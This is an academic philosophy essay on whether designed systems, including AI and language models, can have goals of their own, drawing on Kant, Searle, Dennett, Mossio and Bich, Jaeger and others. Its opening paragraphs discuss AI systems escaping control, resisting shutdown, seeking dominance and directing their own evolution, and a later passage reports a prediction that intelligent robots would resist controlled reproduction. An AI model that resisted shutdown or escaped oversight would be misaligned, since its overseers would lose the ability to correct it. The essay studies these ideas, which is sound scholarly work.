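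Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems might strive for dominance and resist being switched off if they escaped control and evolved for many generations. The Darwinian argument would then apply to them about as well as to rats, and it would have the same weakness at premise 4. The systems might respond only to what had helped their ancestors spread, such as unguarded computers or trusting users. They would also start with the traits people had given them. A reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them.

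Evolution could still be directed even if AI systems escaped human control. Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent AI systems might plan their own evolution, deciding which new features to keep. Lo and Zhao call this agent-directed evolution and model it as a system that generates several variants of itself, evaluates them and keeps the best. The system would then be the breeder, and its successors would have whatever traits met its criteria. If it chose successors according to a goal it already had, that selection would not explain the goal's origin.

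## Whether a purpose given by a maker can become the object's own

A corkscrew is for opening bottles only because people want bottles opened. On the usual view, the purpose belongs to the people who make and use corkscrews, and saying that the corkscrew has it is shorthand. If the same is true of every purpose that comes from a maker, no designed system can have a fundamental goal on the reading that requires the goal to be the system's own. This would include the flight agent, however capable it became.

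### Kant and Searle on borrowed purposes

In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant distinguished a thing's usefulness to something else (outer purposiveness) from purposiveness in its own organisation (inner purposiveness). A river that makes land fertile is useful to grass and farmers, but that doesn't give the river a purpose in itself. A tree, however, grows by turning water and air into its own material, its leaves and trunk keep each other alive, and it produces other trees. Kant described such a thing as both cause and effect of itself. A watch falls in between. Its wheels move one another, but they don't make one another or repair the watch when it breaks, and its organisation comes from the watchmaker.

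According to *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck*, Kant held that we cannot know that a tree, or any other living thing, literally has a purpose. We may use the idea of purpose only as a guide when looking for mechanical explanations. On his analysis, a complex whole literally has a purpose only if that purpose truly explains why its parts are there. We know this about a watch, because a watchmaker put the parts there for a reason. So the watch is the clearer case of purpose, although the purpose is the watchmaker's.

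The philosopher John Searle draws a similar distinction for *intentionality*, the property of being about something or directed at it. A belief can be about the weather, and a goal is directed at an outcome. Searle holds that minds have intentionality intrinsically. *Speech acts and intentionality*, an encyclopedia entry on his work, explains that for Searle the intentionality of language is derived, because words get their meaning from the minds of the people who use them. People who follow Searle would say that a chess program's "goal" of winning is derived in the same way.

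Searle also contrasts features that exist whether or not anyone observes them, such as an electron's mass, with features that depend on observers. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy*, quotes his view that functions "are never intrinsic but are always observer relative". Searle applies this to hearts as well as screwdrivers. He draws the line between minds and everything else, so his view doesn't support the idea that a bacterium's parts have purposes of their own while a machine's parts only get theirs from outside.

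*Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* calls Searle's claim that being a screwdriver is an observer-relative feature "either false or trivial". Designers deliberately gave the screwdriver its shape, and that will remain true even if nobody ever looks at the screwdriver again.

The word "borrowed" causes part of the confusion. Van Moer complains that philosophers mix up *original* intentionality with *intrinsic* intentionality. One natural way to separate them is to ask both where a goal came from and what it depends on now. A woman may have got her love of music from her father, but it doesn't disappear if he loses interest. The corkscrew's purpose seems to be borrowed in both respects, since it came from people and would change if they found another use for corkscrews. Being designed guarantees only that a system's purpose came from someone else. To show that the system can't have a goal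 of its own, one would have to show that the goal still depends on someone else.

### Functions as effects that explain a thing's presence

Larry Wright, whose plankton example showed that goals and functions can differ, proposed an account of function in 1973 that does not mention users. On this account, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so pumping is the heart's function. Philosophers call this account *etiological*, from the Greek word for cause.

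Wright's idea can seem to put the effect before the cause when applied to organisms. *Artificial Life and 'Nature's Purposes'* (Popa, 2020) gives the example of a butterfly whose colours imitate those of another species. The butterfly has the colours before they have protected it from any predator, so its own escapes cannot explain them. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, who developed Wright's idea, appeal to the butterfly's ancestors, which the same colours protected long enough for them to pass the colours on. In their version, a trait's function is whatever selection favoured traits of that type for doing. This allows for malfunction, since a malformed heart that can't pump still belongs to a type that selection favoured for pumping.

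Christopher Boorse objected to Wright's formula with a case in which a hose carrying chlorine to a scientist's laser breaks, and the gas knocks the scientist out before he can repair it. The break is still there because it releases gas, so the formula implies that releasing gas is its function. The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler reply that releasing gas explains why the break persists but not why it came to exist. Justin Garson's more recent version does count persistence, but only where a trait persists better than some alternative in a population, so it excludes the break, which had no such competitor.

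In another of Boorse's cases, a man breaks a barking dog's leg to cause it pain. The fracture is there because he intended that effect, but causing pain is surely not the fracture's function. Basl and Sandler answer that intending an effect and acting on the intention do not always create a function. Someone in a hurry may prop a door open with a laptop, which then functions *as* a doorstop, but that isn't what the laptop is for. This seems right, but they admit that they know of no well-developed account of which intentions and actions do create functions, which they need most for artefacts.

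### The argument that artefacts have a good of their own

Basl and Sandler use the etiological account to argue that artefacts are much more like organisms than we suppose. Their argument has three premises:

1. People selected the parts of almost every artefact because of what those parts do.
2. If selection for their effects explains why a thing has its parts, the thing is goal-directed.
3. Anything goal-directed has a good of its own.

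Basl and Sandler conclude that almost every artefact has a good of its own, meaning that things can be good or bad for it whatever anyone else's interests are. Acid rain, for example, is bad for a sugar maple even though the tree has no mind, and even if nobody cares about it. They distinguish *taking* an interest in something, which requires a mind, from *having* an interest, which they think does not.

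The opening premise is hard to deny. A wheelbarrow has two handles about three feet apart for a reason, and a thermos has a lid for a reason. Basl and Sandler accept the conclusion that artefacts have a good of their own. The other two responses they list are to reject the etiological account of goal-directedness, or to deny that being goal-directed is enough for having a good of one's own.

They reach this position mainly by looking for something that organisms have and artefacts lack. Saying that organisms are alive does not explain why being alive should matter. Responding to disturbances does not set organisms apart, because a computer also does this when it speeds up its fan or removes a virus. A natural origin seems irrelevant, because taking away a bacterium's nutrients is bad for it even if people designed its genome. Being made to be useful also seems irrelevant, because alkaline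 soil is bad for blueberry bushes even though people have bred them for tastier fruit.

In their best example, parents use genetics and upbringing to make their child want to be a musician. The parents' intentions explain why she has this goal, but she is the one who wants to play. This example and the blueberries refute the general rule that a purpose someone else gave you can't be your own. They do not show that a wheelbarrow's purpose is its own. The musician has desires, and the bush grows and resists disease, so something besides another person's reasons might make each one's goal its own.

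Popa, who writes about artificial life, denies that being selected gives a thing goals of its own when a person does the selecting. In a 1991 system by Karl Sims, for example, a person chooses the most attractive images, and the program breeds the next generation from them. Popa also discusses xenobots, tiny living machines made of frog cells. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to find designs that would move or push objects, then shaped the cells by hand to match. Popa concludes that the goals belong to the researchers.

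Popa considers an objection based on Elselijn Kingma's account of dairy cows. On that account, giving more milk than a calf needs helped cows survive and reproduce, and farmers were part of that process. Kingma adds that cows could equally be said to have domesticated humans, by favouring adults who could digest milk. Popa replies that the farmers, unlike the cows, had intentions. This is true, but Basl and Sandler already accept that people's intentions explain why artefacts are as they are. The musician's parents also had intentions, and her goal is still her own. Popa needs a further reason to think xenobots are different.

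The weakest step in the argument is the inference from a thing's parts being chosen for their effects to the whole thing being goal-directed. A designer's choices don't establish what a wheelbarrow aims at, just as selection doesn't establish what a rat aims at. A wheelbarrow does not move until somebody pushes it. If "goal-directed" means only that the whole thing has a function, Basl and Sandler are right that it applies to wheelbarrows, and things can go well or badly for a wheelbarrow relative to that function.

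Whether this amounts to a *good of its own* is less clear. Basl and Sandler suggest that if humans went extinct, sitting in water would still be bad for the cast-iron pans we left behind. That is fairly plausible. But designers choose a bomb's parts so that it will explode, so exploding seems to be good for the bomb even though it destroys it. A defender could reply that salmon also die doing what selection shaped them to do. Basl and Sandler stress that a thing can have a good of its own without anyone being obliged to care about it. This makes their conclusion easier to accept, but it does not imply that the pan has goals.

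### A vending machine moves to Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Daniel Dennett (1988) questions the distinction between borrowed and original purposes as it applies to humans. He starts with an American drinks machine that tests coins. When a coin passes, the machine goes into a state he calls Q, which we can take to mean that a quarter has arrived. Going into Q for a worthless metal disc counts as a mistake only because the machine's designers and owners want quarters.

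Now suppose someone moves the machine to Panama. Vending machines cannot distinguish US quarters from Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck both from the same stock. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but the state that used to mean "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", and accepting a US quarter is now a mistake.

Dennett asks when the meaning of the machine's acceptance changes, and he takes his answer from Millikan. If the Panamanian drinks company chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, the machine is right the first time it accepts one. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although someone may then notice that the machine is useful and give it the job of detecting quarter-balboas. This answer applies the etiological account to a new owner's choice and implies that an object can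 acquire a new function without any physical change.

In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, a reply to critics, Dennett (1993) explains that he chose the vending machine because it is so simple that nobody would think there was a deep fact about its errors. He then challenges his opponents to identify the feature of more complicated systems that would create such a fact.

Dennett thinks that animals have no such feature. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. If the signal from its eye means "fly", the signal is wrong, but if it means "small dark moving thing", it is accurate. To choose between these interpretations, we have to ask what selection favoured the signal for, and Dennett thinks this question may have no exact answer. He says the same about human thoughts, whereas Searle and the philosopher Jerry Fodor hold that there is always a fact about what a person means.

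### The robot and the sleeper

Dennett's other thought experiment involves a much more capable artefact. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can only get there by sleeping in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for over 400 years, and you can't rely on your descendants to look after it. A fixed installation, even in a good location, couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot.

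You will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans. It must find energy, recognise danger and decide when to cooperate with other robots, which may be competing for the same fuel on behalf of their own sleepers. It works out subsidiary goals from its situation, and some of these may take a century to achieve. Despite your best efforts, another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission for a different one.

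If an artefact built for a designer's purpose has only borrowed goals, then the robot's goals are borrowed, because it was built to protect a sleeper. Dennett points out that, in Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, people are in the same position. Natural selection built us as "survival machines" to preserve our genes, which can't plan or act for themselves. By the same reasoning, our goals are borrowed too.

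Dennett's comparison counts against the principle that a thing designed for a purpose cannot have goals of its own, since hardly anyone believes that people have none. He thinks human purposes are real and derived, and that the robot's are real and derived in the same way. If "own" means "not derived from any process of design", then neither we nor the robot have goals of our own. If it means something weaker that is true of people's goals, being designed does not prevent it from being true of the robot's goals too.

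### Whether natural selection has purposes to lend

The obvious reply is that selection isn't an agent. You choose the robot's parts because you want to wake up in 2401, but neither selection nor genes want anything, so nobody lent us our purposes. On this view, purposes began with creatures like us, and we then lent some of them to our machines.

Dennett agrees that selection has no foresight and does not represent reasons, but he says it is sensitive to them, because hearts spread because of their pumping and not their rhythm. In his 1993 reply he argues that selection and engineers differ only in degree, since some engineers are so set in their ways that they adopt whatever solution occurs to them, while others have brilliant insights. This comparison is unconvincing because even a dull engineer has some idea of what a device is meant to do and can notice when it isn't doing it. Selection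 has no such idea, and the difference matters if the question is whether selection had a purpose to give.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, attacks Dennett's comparison using the philosophy of biology. The first objection relies on Elliott Sober's claim that selection only eliminates. Suppose a female has a useful mutation and passes it to her daughter, while the female's brother lacks it and dies. Mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has the trait, and her uncle's death seems irrelevant. Neander replies that selection helps explain such traits when it accumulates changes over many generations. The dispute is unresolved, so Dennett's argument relies on a controversial assumption.

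Nanay's other objection is that design can fully explain an artefact's function, while selection can't fully explain an organ's. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone designed it, or others of its type, to open them. To say that your heart is for pumping because selection favoured your ancestors' hearts for pumping, we must assume that your heart is of the same type as theirs. We can't establish this by shape, because hearts differ between species and a malformed heart is still a heart. We can't establish it by descent either, since an eagle's wing descends from an ancient amphibian's foreleg but is not a foreleg. The most popular answer is that hearts are whatever has the function of pumping blood, which is circular because it relies on the idea of function we were trying to explain.

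This objection may also count against artifacts. If a factory turns out a misshapen corkscrew, we probably count it as a corkscrew because it came from the same drawings as the others, which is itself a fact about descent. A defender of Dennett might also explain function without types, by saying that your heart is for pumping because it comes, through many rounds of copying, from things that spread because they pumped. The eagle's wing has a different function from the amphibian's foreleg because, at some point in its ancestry, limbs began to spread by helping their owners to fly. It may be vague exactly when the function changed, but that doesn't make the account circular.

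If selection has no purposes, as the reply claims, then our goals aren't borrowed from it. But it doesn't follow that the robot's goals are borrowed in any sense that matters. A second robot could be physically identical to the first but descend from self-copying machines that evolved without anyone choosing among them. It would guard a sleeper because doing so once helped its ancestors to spread. By the reply's reasoning, the second robot's goal is its own and the first robot's is not, even though the two would do the same thing in any situation. Owning a goal would then depend only on ancestry. If it depends instead on how the goal works in the system now, either both robots own their goals or neither does.

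The first robot's goal does not depend on anyone's wishes the way the vending machine's purpose does. If the sleeper died in 2200 and the robot couldn't detect the death, it would go on finding fuel and avoiding danger, although this no longer served anybody. A new owner could put the vending machine to a new use just by deciding to, but would have to alter or persuade the robot to get it to carry timber.

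Even so, part of the robot's purpose may depend on its maker. If thieves swapped the sleeper for someone else, the robot might guard the new body just as carefully. That would be a mistake if its goal is to protect *you*, but not if its goal is to protect whoever is in the capsule. Its mechanisms may not settle which goal it has, although your intentions do. Van Moer allows that intentionality can be partly intrinsic and partly observer-relative, and the robot's seems to be a good example. Animals are similar in this respect, since the frog's mechanisms don't settle whether it is after flies or small dark moving things.

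### Swampman

The two robots differ only in their history. A 1987 thought experiment by Donald Davidson removes the history altogether. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman goes to Davidson's house and appears to greet Davidson's friends in English. Davidson held that Swampman cannot recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and that he has no thoughts, because his words and inner states have never had the right connections with the world.

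The etiological account similarly implies that Swampman's heart isn't for anything, because neither selection nor a designer explains why it is there. Basl and Sandler discuss a flower that comes into existence by chance and is physically identical to an ordinary one. Both flowers make nectar and attract pollinators, but according to the etiological account, only the ordinary flower does so as a means to reproduction, and only the ordinary flower has a good of its own. Basl and Sandler admit that treating the two flowers alike is intuitive, but they know of no other plausible explanation of how anything can be good or bad for a plant. Their case therefore depends on the lack of alternatives. Some philosophers think that a thing's need to maintain itself is enough to give it goals, and the chance flower has that need too, since it will wilt without water just as quickly.

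Swampman's functions and his goals may need different treatment. Suppose he is thirsty and heads for the kitchen. If the door is locked, he goes round the back, and if the tap is dry, he looks for a bottle. It is hard to describe this without saying that he is after water, even though his kidneys have no function on the etiological account. A defender of that account can reply that a goal requires an inner state that represents the outcome, and that nothing in Swampman represents water until it has the right history. This reply is consistent, but it makes his success in getting water look like a long series of accidents, when his physical make-up explains that success just as well as Davidson's make-up explained Davidson's.

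A compromise is that the necessary history can be short. Fred Dretske thinks that a system's states can acquire meaning through its own learning. In correspondence with Dennett, he allowed that an artefact could come to have original intentionality in this way, though not at the moment of its creation. Swampman might then start to have goals of his own after some practice with doors and taps. Fodor objects that any line between the learning period and what comes after is arbitrary. Dennett adds that if a lifetime of trial and error can give a state its meaning, then trial and error over the history of a species should too. Both are good objections to the idea that meaning appears at a definite moment, but not to the idea that a built thing can gradually come to have goals of its own.

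A thermostat shows the difference between functions and goals more clearly. If lightning assembled one by chance, it would still turn the heating on and off and hold the room at 20 degrees. But if a wire snapped, nobody could call it broken, as they could an ordinary thermostat, because it never had a function. A maker's intention is therefore enough to give an object a function, but whether the object has a goal, and whether that goal is its own, depends on how the object works.

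## The view that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own

Some biologists and philosophers hold that organisms have goals because they are alive, whatever their history, so even Basl and Sandler's example of a flower that formed by chance would have them. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself and dies if it fails, so unlike a corkscrew, it has something at stake.

Mossio and Bich (2014) develop this view in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*. They identify an organism's goal with the conditions of existence that its own activity helps to maintain, and they call this goal *intrinsic*. A knife's goal, cutting, is *extrinsic* because cutting does not help to maintain the knife.

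They also argue that selection cannot be the deeper source of goals, because it presupposes organisms that already survive and reproduce. Selection among rats does presuppose this, but Spiegelman's RNA molecules underwent selection without maintaining themselves.

### How a cell makes itself

A self-producing system makes and assembles its own physical parts. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this *autopoiesis*. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger 2023) illustrates it with a single free-living cell. The cell's metabolism turns nutrients into proteins and fats. A new protein works only if it folds into the right shape, which depends on the chemical conditions inside the cell. The cell maintains those conditions with a membrane and transport proteins that let nutrients in and waste out. Metabolism supplies the materials for the membrane and these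 proteins. If transport fails, new proteins misfold, and metabolism soon stops because it depends on working proteins.

A system needs more than a causal cycle to produce itself. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea, and the sea feeds the clouds that bring rain, but Mossio and Bich deny that the water cycle has a goal. Each stage only turns into the next, and the slope of the ground, which channels the water, does not depend on the cycle. In a cell, an enzyme channels a reaction without being used up, and the cell replaces the enzyme through other reactions, which other enzymes channel. Mossio and Bich call such channelling structures *constraints*. A system has *closure* when its constraints depend on one another for their production and upkeep.

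Self-production is also *precarious*, meaning that disturbances or a lack of resources can easily interrupt it. A stone can persist without doing anything, but a cell has to work to keep existing. The philosopher Hans Jonas called this situation "needful freedom", because the cell depends on outside supplies but has some control over how it gets them.

### Jaeger's contrasts between organisms and algorithms

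Jaeger argues that algorithms, including language models, have only imposed goals. He accepts that they can have purposes and choose between tasks. But he holds that they always act on behalf of someone who supplied their instructions, objectives and data, whereas no one gave a cell the goal of staying alive.

Jaeger's main contrast is that organisms make themselves and algorithms do not. An algorithm does no work to persist, and people can store, erase and reload it without affecting its performance. The fact that algorithms can be stored is weaker evidence than it seems, because some organisms can be stored too. Bacterial spores and dried tardigrades (microscopic animals) can survive for years with no detectable metabolism and then revive. Jaeger could reply that they become precarious again when they revive, while a running program still does nothing to maintain itself.

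Cells also differ from present computers in their embodiment. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. A cell has no such separation, because its genes specify enzymes it needs to read and copy those genes. However, von Neumann's self-copying machine would, like a cell, build the hardware that reads its description. Jaeger himself likens the cell to a version of that machine that obeys the laws of physics.

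Jaeger also says that algorithms operate in a "small world", where every problem has a defined starting point, target and set of options, while organisms live in a "large world", where they have to work out what the problem is. He concludes that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguous or ill-defined problems. That conclusion is hard to defend now that language models routinely make sense of vague requests. It also concerns what a system can do, and a system could be bad at handling ambiguity and still have a goal of its own.

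So the argument depends mostly on self-production. A goal can be someone's own even if another person supplied it, as with the musician whose parents made her want to play. Jaeger needs to explain why a system that does not make itself could never come to own a goal it was given.

### Heylighen on systems that work for others

Heylighen calls language models *allopoietic*, because they produce something other than themselves, such as answers, and *allotelic*, because their goals come from others. In his account, a model can set itself subgoals, but only to serve what a user wants. People are *autotelic*, meaning they can choose goals based on their own values.

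A language model needs electricity, but Heylighen points out that this need plays no part in its decisions. If the power failed, the model would stop, and the data centre's staff would have to restore the supply. Between prompts the model does nothing, so there is no activity to disturb. A prompt may lead it to write that it feels anxious, but its weights stay the same, and if the user deletes the conversation, no trace remains. Heylighen concludes that language models have *acquired preferences*, meaning that they favour some answers over others, but no *inherent values*, meaning that nothing is good or bad for them.

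This is a plausible reason to doubt that anything is at stake for a language model, but a weaker reason to think that all its goals come from users. Training might leave a model with a goal that no user gave it, even if the model has no metabolism. An agent with access to a data centre's controls might also act to restore the power if its task required it. Heylighen would call that goal borrowed, but then the fact that a model does nothing to maintain its power supply is not what makes its goals borrowed.

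### Van Hateren's internal estimate of fitness

Van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized in Artificial Agents*, bases a system's own goals on reproduction rather than self-maintenance. He defines an organism's true fitness, *f*<sub>true</sub>, as its expected rate of reproduction at a given moment. This rate drops in a famine and is zero at death. He proposes that organisms also contain an estimate of their true fitness, *f*<sub>est</sub>, which is spread across many internal processes and not stored anywhere as a number.

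When the estimate is low, the organism makes larger random changes to its behaviour or structure. If the variance of the changes is proportional to 1/*f*<sub>est</sub>, then when the estimate falls to a quarter of its former value, the variance quadruples and the typical size of a change doubles. Many of the changes lower the estimate further, which leads to still larger changes. When a change helps, the estimate rises and the organism stays close to what worked. The bacterium that turns less often while nutrients are increasing follows a similar rule. These random changes are beneficial on average because the few successful variants can multiply exponentially.

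Van Hateren regards a high *f*<sub>est</sub> as the organism's ultimate goal, which all its other goals serve. He says the estimate is *about* true fitness, because organisms whose estimates were unrelated to it would have died out. But the estimate can include irrelevant factors. A couple with a safe home and high status might therefore have a high estimate and no children, so the theory explains contraception better than the claim that people aim to have descendants. But the theory is hard to test, because almost anything people pursue could be part of the estimate.

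Suppose engineers replace *f*<sub>est</sub> with an assigned goal, *g*<sub>est</sub>, such as moving fast. A slow robot would then vary more than a fast one. Van Hateren expects two problems if the robots reproduce by themselves. First, the number of copies a robot leaves will depend on things like finding energy and materials, which may have little to do with speed. The robot's internal measure then no longer estimates fitness, and he thinks it means something only to the engineers. Second, the measure is part of the robot, so it can change as the robots evolve. Unless the engineers can isolate it, he expects it to turn into an estimate of fitness "gradually, but inevitably", and sooner in more intelligent robots.

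The prediction of drift is reasonable for robots under uncontrolled selection, but it does not apply to a single robot that never reproduces and whose measure stays fixed. Van Hateren allows that people could prevent drift by controlling the robots' reproduction, as farmers do with livestock, although he thinks highly intelligent robots would resist. His claim about meaning is less convincing. If the measure rises and falls with the robot's speed and guides its behaviour, it seems to be about speed. One can deny this only by already accepting that a system's states can be about something only through their connection with fitness.

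### Whether a flame has a goal

If maintaining itself is enough to give a system a goal, a candle flame may have one. Mossio and Bich quote the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who points out that a flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, vaporises wax to supply its own fuel, and creates air currents that bring in oxygen and carry away waste. Researchers disagree about whether the flame contributes to its own existence or the candle and the air fully determine what happens. Mossio and Bich accept that if it does contribute, it has an intrinsic goal, though a much simpler one than an organism's. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) draws the line at closure, which it describes as the step "from a flame to a cell".

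Bich came to think that the earlier account was too permissive, and *Organisational teleology 2.0* (2024) adds a requirement of *regulatory control*, the ability of a system to adjust its own processes to circumstances. Unlike a flame, a cell can do this. At any given time, the cell makes only some of the proteins it can make. It has enzymes that respond to signals by switching other enzymes on or off, and it breaks down glucose for energy only when its energy supply runs low.

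The requirement of regulation does more than exclude flames, since a cell that ran all its reactions at once would not survive. But a thermostat also regulates something, so regulation alone doesn't distinguish organisms from machines. Bich therefore borrows Jonas's distinction between *serving* a purpose and *having* one. A feedback mechanism by itself only serves a purpose, and the purpose belongs to the organism whose parts produce and maintain one another. For Bich, self-production gives the organism its goal, and regulation lets it pursue that goal actively.

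### A robot that repairs itself

Heylighen doubts that a robot that finds its own power and replaces its worn parts would have inherent values, because its body is mostly hard, inert material and needs only electricity. Jaeger says that putting an algorithm in a robot changes little, since people still have to provide the sensors and motors. He thinks the algorithm would have to produce its own hardware "according to its own intrinsic goals". This requirement is too strong, because on his account a cell has intrinsic goals *as a result of* making itself.

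A self-maintaining system doesn't have to make everything it needs. People, for example, have to get vitamin C from food. Mossio and Bich require only that a system produce some of the constraints on its own activity and that these constraints depend on one another, a condition they call closure. A robot that fits new wheels from a factory's stock doesn't meet this condition, but one that mined ore and built its own motors and chips might. *A Matter of Time* (2026) says only that repair and goals are mostly anchored outside *presently conventional* machines. Mossio and Bich expect that any non-living system with closure would be complex enough to count as nearly biological, and they would accept that it had an intrinsic goal, so their view does not rule out a designed system with a goal of its own.

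The self-maintenance view might still be wrong about which goal is a system's own. Suppose Dennett's robot, which guards a sleeper in a capsule, can make all its own parts. In a fire it can save either itself or the capsule, and it saves the capsule. On the self-maintenance view, the robot's own goal is to keep itself going, and the goal of guarding the sleeper is imposed by the sleeper. But the robot repairs itself in order to guard the sleeper, so the view gets the robot's priorities backwards.

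### A machine made of living cells

*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) compares the goals of AI systems to the function of a bed, which comes from its makers and users. It adds that the natural materials in an artefact keep their own ends. A xenobot, for example, is made of frog cells that maintain themselves and that researchers arranged to push objects around. By the paper's reasoning, the cells keep their own goals, and pushing objects is the researchers' goal.

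The xenobot as a whole may also have a goal. Mossio and Bich say that a many-celled organism and its individual cells can both have closure. A xenobot can close its wounds and live for days on food stored in its cells. If that is enough self-maintenance, the xenobot has the goal of staying intact. In that case, Popa was right that pushing objects is not the xenobot's own goal, but wrong if she meant that a designed thing can have no goals of its own.

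### A person who chooses death

A hunger striker who dies for a political cause does not seem to have her own survival as her fundamental goal. In a footnote on such exceptions, Jaeger attributes most self-sacrifice to inclusive fitness and regards suicide as a rare case in which a person overcomes the survival instinct with considerable effort.

Inclusive fitness is an odd explanation for a defender of this view to use, because it treats survival as a means to reproduction and so gives selection the main role again. It also may not apply to the hunger striker, who need not be helping any relatives. Her aim of changing a law is clearly her own, and she pursues it even though this harms the bodily processes that are supposed to give her goals.

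A defender could fall back on the weaker claim that only self-maintaining systems can have goals of their own, but that these goals need not include survival. Heylighen's account of autotely fits this claim, since people can choose distant goals using values that evolved to keep their ancestors alive. But in the original argument, an organism's goal was what keeps it in existence. If the striker can have a goal that works against their own survival, we need some other reason to think that a system that doesn't maintain itself can't have goals of its own.

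### What self-maintenance explains

Maturana and Varela themselves denied that self-producing systems have goals. Mossio and Bich answer that this denial obscures how organisms differ from everything else. But one can describe that difference by saying that organisms produce themselves, without adding that they aim to.

Mossio and Bich also argue that self-maintenance gives a system norms, because the system has to behave in certain ways or cease to exist. A candle flame likewise has to keep vaporising wax or go out, but this is a condition for the flame's survival and does not show that the flame is aiming at anything. García-Valdecasas (2021) argues in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that theories of this kind cannot specify the norms they need. He adds that autocatalysis, in which chemicals promote their own production, meets the definition of autopoiesis without having a goal.

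Self-maintenance is more useful for deciding *which* goal a system has, if we already have reason to think it has one. Whether the right temperature for a thermostat is 20 degrees or 25 depends on its owner. A rat's body also keeps its temperature within a range, but the right range doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, because the rat will die if its temperature goes too far outside it.

Even so, what keeps an animal alive may differ from what it aims at. Rats readily drink water sweetened with saccharin, which provides no energy, because they are responding to sweetness, which usually accompanies food. So inferring that a rat aims to stay alive because its behaviour keeps it alive has the same weakness as inferring that it aims to reproduce because selection favoured behaviour that led to reproduction.

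### A cell with no ancestors

Suppose chemists build a cell from simple chemicals, using their own design and no genes copied from nature. It repairs its membrane, swims towards nutrients and eventually divides. If goals come from natural selection, the first cell has none, because it has no history of selection. Its parts may still have functions on the etiological account, since the chemists chose them for their effects.

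On Mossio and Bich's account, the cell has an intrinsic goal as soon as it maintains itself, regardless of who made it or why. Its membrane would then also have a function, because *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) defines a part's function by its role in a self-maintaining system. Heylighen's position is less clear. He says that evolution turned the kind of outside force that drives a flame into an organism's internal drive, but the chemists might have built the same drive into the cell without evolution.

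Once the cell has descendants, selection may start to remove those with leaky membranes. A selection theorist can then say that the survivors' membranes are for keeping the cell's contents in. But a survivor could be an exact copy of the first cell, and, as with the two identical robots, ancestry alone is a poor reason to say that only one of them has a goal. The self-maintenance view therefore handles this case better. The selection view can also count too many things as having goals, as the self-maintenance view may with flames. Mossio and Bich cite the philosopher Mark Bedau's suggestion that some crystals might undergo natural selection, in which case they would have goals too on the selection view.

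But suppose the chemists built the cell to clean up a pollutant. It swims towards the pollutant just as it swims towards food, using the same kind of sensor, and bursts once it has digested a certain amount of the pollutant. On Mossio and Bich's account, seeking food serves the cell's own goal, while seeking the pollutant serves only the chemists'. The only difference between the two pursuits is that food keeps the cell alive.

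## Attributing goals from behaviour and internal structure

On several accounts of goals, whether a system has a goal depends on what it does, or on what it does and how it works inside. It doesn't matter whether selection, a chemist or a lightning strike produced the system. These accounts imply that an observer who saw the pollutant-eating cell swim towards food one day and towards the pollutant the next would be right to treat the two pursuits alike.

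### Torpedoes and feedback

One such account comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to the Second World War, when Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of *negative feedback*, in which a system responds to the gap between its present state and a target by narrowing it.

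Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used this idea to work out which machines have purposes. A clock runs in an orderly way, but not towards any final state. A gun may serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. But a torpedo that homes in on its target is "intrinsically purposeful", because signals from the target keep correcting its course. (This is a weaker sense of "intrinsic" than Mossio and Bich's, since a torpedo destroys itself when it succeeds.) The same analysis covers animals. An amoeba follows whatever it is responding to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be, which requires prediction as well as feedback.

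Feedback can also go wrong. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, turn back too sharply, overshoot further on the other side and eventually miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, whose hand swings more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouth. The comparison suggests that human movement depends on feedback. But it counts against identifying goals with feedback, because the patient is still trying to drink while the feedback that should guide their hand is failing.

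### Nagel's two marks and the marble

The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed two behavioural marks of a goal. Bedau calls them plasticity and persistence in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach the same end by different routes or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if, within limits, the system adjusts when something threatens to prevent that end.

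Nagel's example is the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. After a long drink the kidneys remove more, and after heavy sweating they remove less and the muscles release more. A thermostat also has both marks of goal-directed behaviour. With its heater, it can bring a room to 20 degrees from 15 or from 18, and restore that temperature after someone opens a window in winter. On a hot day, however, it can only switch the heater off.

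A marble in a bowl has these features too. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns if nudged, but hardly anyone thinks it aims at the bottom. One could still accept that the marble has a goal. Tugby, in *Teleology*, counts his thermostats and houseplants as arguably goal-directed and thinks even the water cycle might be. Nagel was unwilling to go this far, because nearly every process that settles into a stable state would then have a goal, and the concept would be superfluous.

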